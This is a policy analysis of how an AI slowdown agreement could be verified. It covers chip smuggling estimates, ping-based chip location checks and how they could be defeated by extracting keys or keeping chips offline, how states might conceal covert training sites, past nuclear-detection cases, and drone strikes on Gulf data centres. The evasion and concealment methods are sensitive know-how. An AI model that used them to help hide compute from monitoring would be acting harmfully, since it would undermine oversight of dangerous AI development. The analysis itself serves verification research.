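CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from 20,000 to 800,000. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the total smuggled through the end of 2025 was about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. Even 290,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days if one operator had them all.

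Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from legitimate sales channels. Epoch's researchers collected allegations from indictments and press investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. Their central assumption is that authorities and journalists detect about a quarter of all diversion, but they consider anything from 10% to 80% plausible. This method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

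The second method starts with sales by vendors in China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips without a vendor. The median estimate is 700,000.

The two results are close, but both ranges are so wide that this is only modestly reassuring. The first method depends most on the detection rate, for which the researchers had no direct measurement. They were guided partly by the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The list of allegations is also lopsided, with Megaspeed and a case involving the American server manufacturer Supermicro accounting for about nine-tenths of it.

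US prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company, which passed much of it on to China. In the indictment, they explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, though other passages suggest they believe at least half of the total arrived. A broker has pleaded guilty, and in August 2026 Taiwan indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reported that on 1 October US authorities arrested a man they accuse of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore.

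Nvidia calls the diversion "a drop in the bucket" and says the amount found in recent court cases comes to less than half a percent. That doesn't contradict Epoch AI's 3%, because Nvidia is counting only the diversion that reached a court.

Smuggled chips are not necessarily in a covert facility, since selling them is legal inside China and many of the buyers seem to be ordinary businesses. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Chips scattered among hundreds of buyers cannot complete a large training run unless somebody gathers them or links the sites. The smuggling figures are better evidence of gaps in the records than of a secret project. They also show that a determined buyer could obtain several thousand chips, as buyers have apparently done repeatedly.

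Operators occasionally expose their chips by accident. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 4,724 Nvidia chips, 32 of them B300s, through monitoring software that operators had left open to the internet. The internet addresses appeared to be in China, but Lava warned that traffic can pass through China from hardware located elsewhere. A competent operator of a covert facility would not leave such software exposed.

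### Rented chips abroad

A developer can also use chips without importing them, by renting time on a data centre in another country. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its smuggling estimates because US rules generally allowed renting at the time. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026 to restrict it. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that serves customers in countries barred from buying them, according to eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations*.

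A customer who rents chips may stay hidden even when the building's location is known. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Counting missing chips would not reveal the second arrangement, because no chips are missing. Customer records might, and the data centre's host government could demand them. That government could also have the power cut off without using missiles.

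### Chips that never cross a border

Sales and customs records are of little use for chips that China makes itself. Huawei designs AI chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip manufacturer, produces them. Outsiders can see SMIC's factories, but without inspectors inside them they have to estimate the output. Three stages limit it:

finished chips = the smallest of:
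- wafers × chips per wafer × yield
- memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip
- packaging capacity

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, so SMIC has to produce fine patterns with older deep-ultraviolet machines. These need more steps per layer, which creates more chances for defects and tends to lower the yield, the share of chips that work. If, for example, each wafer held 60 large chips, a thousand wafers would produce 18,000 working chips at a 30% yield and 30,000 at 50%. An intelligence agency that knew the exact number of wafers, but only that the yield was between 30% and 50%, could be wrong by as many as 12,000 chips.

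Investigators could also check chip counts against the supply of high-bandwidth memory. None of the three main producers is Chinese, so China must use stockpiles, smuggle memory in or make its own. If investigators knew how much memory was available, they could calculate the maximum number of finished chips without knowing the yield. That maximum will become less informative as Chinese companies such as ChangXin Memory Technologies develop their own high-bandwidth memory.

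Epoch AI's figures imply a loose upper limit on China's domestic chip output. Its list of allegations covers about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or about a quarter of what China had legally imported or produced at home by the end of 2025, so that total was about 1.2 million. Legal imports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export rules, made up about 220,000 H100-equivalents of the total. That leaves roughly a million for Chinese chips and all other legal imports combined. The "Chinese" share may also include processors that Huawei obtained from TSMC.

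A million H100-equivalents would still be enough for several runs of 10^27 FLOP, and the number will probably grow. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that the US decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China has not altered China's drive to build its own AI supply chain. Lawmakers in Washington want to slow that drive with the proposed MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines for deep-ultraviolet lithography and advanced etching. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), the act would apply to whole companies and their affiliates, so a manufacturer could not buy a machine for an old plant and later move it to an advanced one.

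An agreement that gave inspectors access to Chinese factories would let them count chips as they left the production line. Without such an agreement, a foreign government would have to add a large and uncertain number of Chinese-made chips to its estimate of the missing ones.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A location check could replace some of this guesswork. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware that identifies that particular chip. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. The landmark measures how long the reply takes, and since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay gives a maximum distance:

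maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre. A reply after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through fibre. Suppose a chip sold for use in Singapore is installed in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. Its reply to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 30 milliseconds, and about 45 by fibre. The smuggler could only make the reply slower. Routing the traffic through a computer in Singapore would not help, because the signed reply would still have to come from Beijing.

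A slow reply is harder to interpret, since congestion or an indirect cable route also causes delay. It is also harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on. A round trip by fibre between Hanoi and the southern Chinese city of Nanning takes only about 3 milliseconds, so a few milliseconds of ordinary network delay could hide which city a chip is in. Landmarks therefore have to be close to the chips they are used to check.

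The main security weakness is the private key. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. A small device near the landmark could hold a copy of the key and reply promptly while the real chip worked in another country. Checks that rely on software or firmware are easier to defeat than tamper-proof hardware, which would need considerably more research and development. FAI's *The Chip Security Act* argues that even software or firmware checks would deter large projects, because the operator would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. This seems reasonable for smugglers with limited budgets, but a government would have better laboratories and could keep trying for longer.

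A much simpler option for a covert operator is never to connect the chips to an outside network. Training doesn't require an internet connection if the data is already on site. The landmark would receive no reply, so investigators would learn that a chip was missing but not where it was. Some chips would also stop replying because they had broken or were in storage. Even so, a list of chips that had stopped replying, with their last confirmed addresses, would be much better than what exists now. If ten thousand chips stopped replying in the same month, investigators would have a serious lead and could start with the last owner.

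CSET's researchers compared five kinds of location check: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and ping-based methods. Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met their standards for being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. But the researchers were studying how to enforce export controls, where the goal is to break up large smuggling rings and some leakage is acceptable. Feldgoise says preventing all smuggling would be impossible. The same leakage would be unacceptable under a treaty meant to stop even one forbidden project.

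### US law in late 2026

As of 3 December 2026, no US law required location checks on AI chips. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, and its supporters now want to attach it to the annual defence bill. The head of an advocacy group that favours the pending chip measures said there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of them would pass (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

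The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The company's recent actions make it fairly believable, at least about the technology.

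On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify where their chips are. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the software collects measurements such as power use, temperature and network delay, then signs them with a certificate built into each chip. It covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. That is a very small part of the world stock, which is in the millions.

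The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reported in May that the bill still needed House approval. Informants could help where location checks fail, because an engineer or truck driver may know the address of a site whose chips never go online.

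None of these measures would let the US government switch off a diverted chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause stating that the bill does not require a kill switch or any mechanism that restricts a chip to a certain area. Foster plans to propose a stricter measure in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate. Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If the check also stopped unlicensed chips from computing offline, a diverted chip could become useless without anybody finding it. But a US licensing law would not cover Huawei's chips, and it would not affect older chips unless Nvidia could add the check remotely.

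## Would a deliberately hidden project be found in time?

Foreign intelligence services would probably find a hidden project that needed ten years to succeed, but they could easily miss one that needed only a few months. Even if they identified the right building, they might not be sure enough of its purpose to justify an attack.

The 10 MW limit for satellites applies when the operator hides nothing. A state that expected a search would use active concealment, such as making a facility look like something else or leave fewer traces. Koopmanschap and Barten judge from public evidence that nobody can then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they acknowledge that intelligence agencies might do better. At 40% utilisation, the smallest of these sites would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and the largest about 29 days.

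### What concealment changes

A site that generates its own electricity no longer appears in a utility's records, but it needs fuel. Diesel generators supplying 100 MW at 40% efficiency would burn about 600,000 litres a day, or roughly 20 tanker trucks' worth. A 10 MW site would need only two trucks a day, which would be much less noticeable. A gas pipeline or a dam would avoid the deliveries but limit where the site could be. The AI Futures Project's scenario, discussed below, includes a covert Chinese programme under a hydroelectric dam.

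Putting the chips inside an existing industrial plant hides them better. A smelter already has a substation, a heavy load day and night, and a lot of waste heat. If the plant normally draws 300 MW, another 10 MW is a 3% increase, which could come from an ordinary change in output. Another 100 MW would be much harder to explain.

The operator can also restrict what the staff know and whom they meet. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how workers at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lived on site and could not communicate freely with the outside world. After Edward Snowden leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, the agency began requiring two authorised people to approve sensitive decisions, and it watched its staff for unusual behaviour. A covert AI project could copy all these measures. But isolation did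 not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos, from passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union.

### People, purchases and heat

Secrecy can reduce the chance that any one person talks, but a large project has to trust many people. Suppose 300 people know what a site is for, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of telling a foreign government. The chance that at least one does is 26% in a year and 95% in ten years. If each person's chance is only 0.01%, those figures fall to 3% and 26%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would depend heavily on the country. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but a purge or a change of government could push many of them to talk at once.

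Smaller facilities have an advantage here too because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, they employ fewer people and attract less public attention. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers, four include human intelligence (information from people, such as spies and defectors) or interviews, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. The last idea has a precedent from 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

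Legal protection for whistleblowers would help most in a country whose courts could enforce it. An engineer who exposed a secret state project in an authoritarian country would risk prison or execution, so foreign governments would have to recruit the engineer as a spy or wait for a defection. Recruiting spies is particularly hard in China. According to American press reports, Chinese authorities killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012.

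AI may make spying more valuable and more difficult. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and flood the world with disinformation, so human sources will matter more. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use software to predict where an intelligence officer will operate next. A state with the most advanced AI would presumably be good at that.

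Purchases leave records even when the quantities are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to identify at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutes had bought between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and gone through companies without the relevant credentials. C4ADS found the chips because the buyers left official records, whereas a secret programme could keep its contracts classified. It would still need transformers, switches and cooling equipment, and some suppliers would know they had delivered a large order to an odd address.

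The operator cannot avoid producing heat, and can only move it or mix it with heat from another source, such as a factory. An analyst might notice that a factory gives off more heat than its output can account for, but would need a good estimate of its real output and a reason to look at that factory.

### How outsiders found secret nuclear sites

Secret nuclear programmes provide the best historical evidence on whether states can hide large technical projects. The table covers four of them.

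| Site or programme | Secret work began | Outsiders identified it | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | about 1982 | mid-1991 | Already enriching small amounts of uranium |
| Natanz, Iran | about 2000 | by August 2002 | Under construction |
| Fordow, Iran | between 2002 and 2006 | by September 2009 | About two years from operation |
| Al Kibar, Syria | about 2001 | spring 2007 | Nearly complete |

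Iraq came closest to success. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began enriching uranium, mainly with huge electromagnets called calutrons. The United States had used these in the Second World War and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for them. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly, but they checked only the material that Iraq had declared. The main production plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence of its own, and buried cables supplied its power.

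The programme stayed hidden for about nine years, and it took a war to expose it. When the bombing began in January 1991, the American-led coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later found more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's official survey of the air war. An Iraqi engineer who defected after the fighting told American officials about the calutrons. His information was decisive because analysts now knew what to look for. Satellite images then showed Iraqis moving large metal discs, and in June inspectors photographed the equipment leaving on trucks while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

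In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. Construction had begun about two years earlier, but Iran had kept its wider centrifuge programme secret since the mid-1980s. The group credited sources inside Iran, though others suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave it the information. American intelligence reportedly knew about the site already. Inspectors first visited in February 2003, before Iran had put any uranium into the centrifuges at Natanz.

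The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, in September 2009. Iran had written to the IAEA about it four days earlier, apparently because it realised the plant had been discovered. Iran said it had started the project in 2007. The IAEA had satellite images of construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006, so Iran had hidden the plant for at least three years and perhaps seven. American officials said they had been watching it for some time. They have not explained what first drew their attention, so it is unclear how much insiders helped.

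Syria hid its reactor at Al Kibar for about six years. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but couldn't tell what it was, partly because Syria had covered the reactor's distinctive shape with false walls and a false roof. The crucial evidence came in 2007, when Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building. According to press accounts, its agents copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. Israel bombed the site that September, when American intelligence believed the reactor was close to operating.

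Outsiders therefore identified three of the four sites before the sites could operate. This fraction overstates the detection rate, because a site that nobody ever found would not be on the list. In these cases, satellite images were often most useful after a person or a document had explained what they showed.

### Why AI facilities may be harder or easier to find

A nuclear programme takes much longer than a training run. Fordow was still two years from enriching uranium when Western leaders exposed it, and Iran would then have needed more time to build a weapon. An AI project could finish its run in 100 days and move the weights elsewhere. Fordow and Al Kibar would still have been worth attacking if analysts had identified them a year later, but a year's delay in finding an AI facility could make an attack pointless.

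Nuclear material also leaves distinctive traces. In 2008 IAEA inspectors collected uranium particles at Al Kibar, even though Syria had cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building. A forbidden training run leaves no equivalent trace. The heat from a data centre does not reveal whether the work inside is forbidden, and the same chips may have done legal work the day before.

Another problem is that data centres have many legitimate uses, so an analyst learns much less from finding a building that looks like one than from finding a centrifuge plant. Centrifuge plants are rare and have few innocent explanations.

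In some ways, a covert AI facility would be easier to find than a covert nuclear one. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which together would probably draw no more than a few megawatts, while an AI facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 100 MW or more. The advanced chip supply chain also passes through very few companies, whereas Iraq could make much of its calutron equipment itself. But Iraq, Iran and Syria were much weaker than the states that spied on them. Against China or the United States, a foreign intelligence service would have a larger territory to search and a much more capable opponent.

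### The Plan A estimates

The most detailed attempt to quantify a covert AI project comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The two governments control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Its Covert Project Supplement considers how much China could hold back.

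The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most AI chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that investigators can trace many of the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. He reports that the group expects this process to locate 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo similarly said in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99% of AI-relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare.

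The group assumed that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both sides act competently. It estimated, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. In a public online discussion, the median was given as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the group specified that this was the amount before any later detection. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

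These numbers are more consistent than they first appear. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and the table uses that total to convert between shares and quantities.

| Estimate | Share of world capacity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario branch | 0.25% | 500,000 |
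| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the 80% interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Chips not located, in Alexander's summary | 1.5% | 3 million |

Alexander's 98.5% is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the interval, and the scenario branch is on the optimistic side of the median. Even the median is more than twice Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China through 2025. A median that high is plausible because the world has about ten times as many chips in the scenario as it has now, and because a government diverting its own companies' chips doesn't have to smuggle them.

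China would also need somewhere to run the chips. Epoch AI projects that one site will use 0.44 kW per H100-equivalent in 2028. At that rate, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 220 MW, and one with 1.5 million would draw about 660 MW. Those are very large loads to hide at one location.

### How likely is detection, according to Plan A?

In the scenario, a covert project succeeds only if it stays hidden and progresses quickly enough. The AI Futures Project puts the probability of both at less than 10%, according to a passage a reader quotes on its blog.

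That doesn't mean the chance of detection is above 90%. If a project had a 30% chance of staying hidden, and then a one-in-three chance of progressing quickly enough, its chance of doing both would be 10%. Much of the group's confidence comes from its belief that the project would be slow. Alexander says it would take more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

One reader was baffled that the scenario's covert project does not reach superintelligence until about 2044, when an unrestricted race would produce it in 2031, about a year after the pause begins. The reader asked why a year's work should take more than ten years, especially if other researchers have to publish their methods. The group replied that progress depends heavily on computing capacity. The covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, while about 100 million of the world's 200 million go to AI research and development,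 200 times as many. The group also said that one of its main reasons for slowing research on algorithms is to limit the new methods that reach covert projects.

The reply explains the direction of the effect better than its size. If progress were proportional to compute, a year of work would take the covert project 200 years. If progress grew with the square root of compute, it would take about 14 years, which is close to the scenario's figure. Under the square-root rule, a project with the median 1.5 million would need only about eight years, and one with 3 million about six. These estimates are much cruder than the group's model, but they show how much the result depends on the branch's choice of 500,000.

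The group expects to be very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because it thinks lie detectors and better methods for verifying AI work will be available by then. Without those tools, it is less sure, but still thinks somebody would very likely find a project of this size. One member estimates about a two in three chance that such lie detectors will exist if AI has reached the level of top human experts. Nobody has built one yet, so a government deciding whether to sign an agreement in the next few years couldn't rely on them.

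### Objections from readers

A reader on the group's blog thinks China might run a covert project even if it expected the project to fail, because the agreement would still slow American progress. This objection weakens the group's argument that cheating would not be worthwhile, because China would have little to lose by trying if being caught had no serious consequences. It doesn't change the probability that a covert project would succeed.

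Another reader is less worried about covert projects than the AI Futures Project is. He favours a harsher plan, under which governments would also dismantle the factories and machines that make advanced chips. He argues that governments willing to do this would be afraid of AI themselves, and would know that espionage was more than 70% likely to expose a cheat, who would then probably be bombed. Someone else replied that fear would not remove the incentive to cheat, since either country could still gain power by developing slightly more capable AI than the agreement allowed.

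The group argued that under Plan A, a hidden project with 100,000 chips would not give a country much advantage, because the legal projects would have so many more. If the world had destroyed its chip supply, the same 100,000 chips could be very important. The hidden project might spend a decade improving its methods and end up a few years from superintelligence while everyone else had stopped. A stricter ban could therefore require better detection.

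Chip failures would help the searchers. The reader who favours dismantling the supply chain believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, a project that began with 500,000 would have about 174,000 left after ten years. It could buy replacements, but each purchase would give someone another chance to notice. Another participant expects hidden stocks to shrink also because new officials may disapprove of the project, staff may leak, and someone may be tempted to sell the chips. Intelligence agencies would also have more time to look.

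### How long the search can take

These arguments all depend on the project lasting for years. The next table shows the chance of detecting a project within each of three periods if the probability of detection is the same every year. The middle column covers two years of construction plus a 100-day training run.

| Chance of detection per year | During a 100-day run | Construction plus the run | Over ten years |
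|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 11% | 40% |
| 10% | 3% | 21% | 65% |
| 20% | 6% | 40% | 89% |
| 30% | 9% | 56% | 97% |

A service with a 20% chance of finding the project each year would very probably find it within ten years, but would have a 60% chance of missing it if the whole project took just over two years. If the reader's 70% applies to a ten-year project, it is equivalent to about 11% a year, or about 3% over a single training run.

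The chance of finding a hidden project would vary from year to year. Construction is conspicuous, and a project might be most exposed when it is buying chips and recruiting staff. After that, a disciplined operator could run the site for years with little new activity. Searchers would also need time after the first clue to confirm what they had found. In Syria, confirmation took so long that the suspicious building was by then a nearly finished reactor.

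An agreement can improve these odds by starting early. If governments locate the chips before anyone is close to a dangerous system, a covert project has to do much more of its work in secret. If governments waited until the last year before a breakthrough, the searchers would have the odds shown on the left-hand side of the table.

### Why most suspicious sites would be innocent

A search that is good at recognising covert facilities can still produce mostly false alarms if only a small share of the candidate sites are covert facilities (a low base rate).

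Imagine a country with 10,000 candidate sites, one of which is a covert facility. An initial screen, perhaps using satellite images, flags a covert facility 95% of the time and an innocent site 1% of the time. It will flag about 100 innocent sites, so any given flagged site has a less than 1% chance of being the covert facility. Investigators then apply an independent second test, which catches 90% of covert facilities and also has a 1% false-alarm rate.

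| Stage | Expected real sites remaining | Expected innocent sites remaining | Chance that a remaining site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1 | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| After the first test | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| After the second test | 0.86 | 1 | 46% |
| After a third test (90% and 1%) | 0.77 | 0.01 | 99% |

The calculation multiplies the odds by the same kind of factor each time:

new odds = old odds × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

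The first test multiplies the initial odds of 1 to 9,999 by 95 and the second by 90, giving odds of about 0.86 to 1, or a probability of 46%. A third test as good as the second would raise the probability to almost 99%. But each test could also clear the real site by mistake, and investigators who used all three would miss it 23% of the time.

The searchers in this example already know that a covert facility exists, which makes their task easier. If they thought there was only a 50% chance that one existed, a site that passed two tests would have about a 30% chance of being the covert facility.

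Independence is an even bigger assumption. If 20 of the 100 false alarms are cryptocurrency mines and the second test measures heat, the mines will be flagged again for the same reason, so about 21 innocent sites will remain instead of one. The probability that a remaining site is real is then 4%. A test that uses a different kind of evidence, such as an engineer's testimony, is worth much more than another image of the same site. This helps explain why insiders were so important in the nuclear cases.

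### How certain would an attacker need to be?

Few governments would bomb another country's industrial site on a 46% chance that they were right. There is no agreed figure for what would be enough, but a simple rule shows what the disagreement is about. If B is the net benefit of attacking a real covert facility and C is the harm of attacking an innocent site, an attack makes sense only when

probability that the site is real > C ÷ (B + C)

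If the two are equally large, the attacker needs to be more than 50% sure. If a mistake is nine times as bad, perhaps because it could start a war with a nuclear power, the threshold is 90%. Someone who thinks an undetected project could kill everyone might reverse the ratio and accept 10%. Taken far enough, that reasoning would justify bombing all 100 sites from the first screen, so a threshold based only on the danger of AI offers very little protection against a disastrous mistake. B also has to account for the chance that the strike fails or the project recovers.

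Past decisions suggest that before attacking a facility, governments sometimes want to know what it is for as well as what it is. In 2007 American intelligence had high confidence that Al Kibar was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because nobody had found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. For an AI facility, the equivalent would be knowing that a building contained 50,000 chips without knowing whether they were training a forbidden model. Satellite images could hardly show what the chips were doing, so the evidence might have to come from an insider.

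Governments have also attacked on weaker evidence. In August 1998 the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, mainly because a soil sample appeared to contain an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. Outside experts challenged the sample, and American officials never produced convincing public proof that the factory had made chemical weapons.

That same month, reports emerged that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. The United States negotiated a visit instead of attacking, and in May 1999 its inspectors found a large, unfinished and empty tunnel complex. A similar inspection could provide the missing third test for an AI facility. A refusal would reasonably increase suspicion, but states also refuse inspections to protect military or commercial secrets unrelated to AI.

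## What does a strike do to a data centre, and how long does the damage last?

A few drones can put an ordinary data centre out of action for more than six months, even if they destroy only a small part of it. Whether that stops an AI project depends mostly on what the operator keeps at other sites. An operator with a recent copy of the model's weights and a second set of chips there could resume within days, while one that kept everything in the same building might need more than two years.

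### The attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The best evidence comes from the war that followed the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises the data centre industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

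AWS reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*. Water from firefighting then caused more damage. Citing an internal AWS document that Business Insider obtained, Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* reports that at one site in Dubai, 14 server racks stopped working, the strike affected five more, and the cooling failed. The document describes the hit on a second Dubai site as indirect, although AWS had said publicly that drones struck both sites directly.

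Nineteen racks would account for less than 2% of the power at a traditional data centre. *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, gives 5 to 15 kW for an ordinary server rack and 20 MW or more for a traditional data centre. If the document is accurate, the loss of power and cooling probably did much more to stop the site than the explosion did.

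AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network, and the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometres apart. A region can keep working if it loses one zone. The attack shut down two of the three zones in the Emirates, which disrupted several large banks and the ride-hailing company Careem. In Bahrain, a near miss caused what AWS called a localised power issue, which shut down one zone.

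Drones disrupted the Bahrain region again on 24 March, and a fire reportedly broke out at a site there on 1 April. By the end of April, a second zone had failed and the whole region was offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the two updates that AWS published on 15 September, 198 days after the first attack. AWS could not recover any data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two zones, and its next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes AWS's admission that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

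The permanent loss of data is hard to explain if only 19 racks were affected. Either the document's count came from an early, incomplete survey, or water, fire and later attacks ruined much more equipment.

Estimates of how much AWS had restored by September are less reliable. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, an article from the Iranian news agency ABNA, cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that five of more than 130 services had been restored in the Emirates, and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. The same article says that OpenAI's project in Abu Dhabi has stopped completely, but the project's developer told Bloomberg that the first 200 MW would be ready by the end of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

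On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. The claim is best treated as unproven. Neither Amazon nor American or Bahraini officials had confirmed it by the next day, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The outage there isn't evidence either way, because the region had already been offline for months. ABNA says satellite images confirm the attack but doesn't identify the images. The Guards have made other doubtful claims. Freedom Bunker's *Iran Hits Bahrain Again* (2026) quotes US Central Command denying two of them within a week in November, though Central Command is also a party to the war.

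Vogt and Kollars report that an attack also damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the first strikes. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that a strike on 11 March hit a data centre in Tehran linked to the Iranian bank Sepah. On 30 November, Cook (2026) reported in *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* that the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had threatened to attack American-linked data centres in the region if the United States resumed its strikes.

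### How far the Gulf case applies to a covert facility

These sites were large buildings above ground with a known owner, so Iran did not have to search for them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and "on Google Maps".

The sites also ran cloud services, which consist of many separate jobs for different customers. An operator can move those jobs one at a time to any data centre with room. A training run is a single job on thousands of closely linked chips, so it can move only to another large cluster. A strike therefore disrupts a training run more than it disrupts cloud services, unless the operator has a spare cluster.

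Losing its outside data connection would ruin a cloud business but not a training run that already has its data. Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf* reports that analysts who spoke to CNN named two weak points of the Gulf's data centres, the buildings with their power supply and the cables that carry data. One of the analysts said that without a reliable connection even a fully powered data centre could become an isolated collection of hardware.

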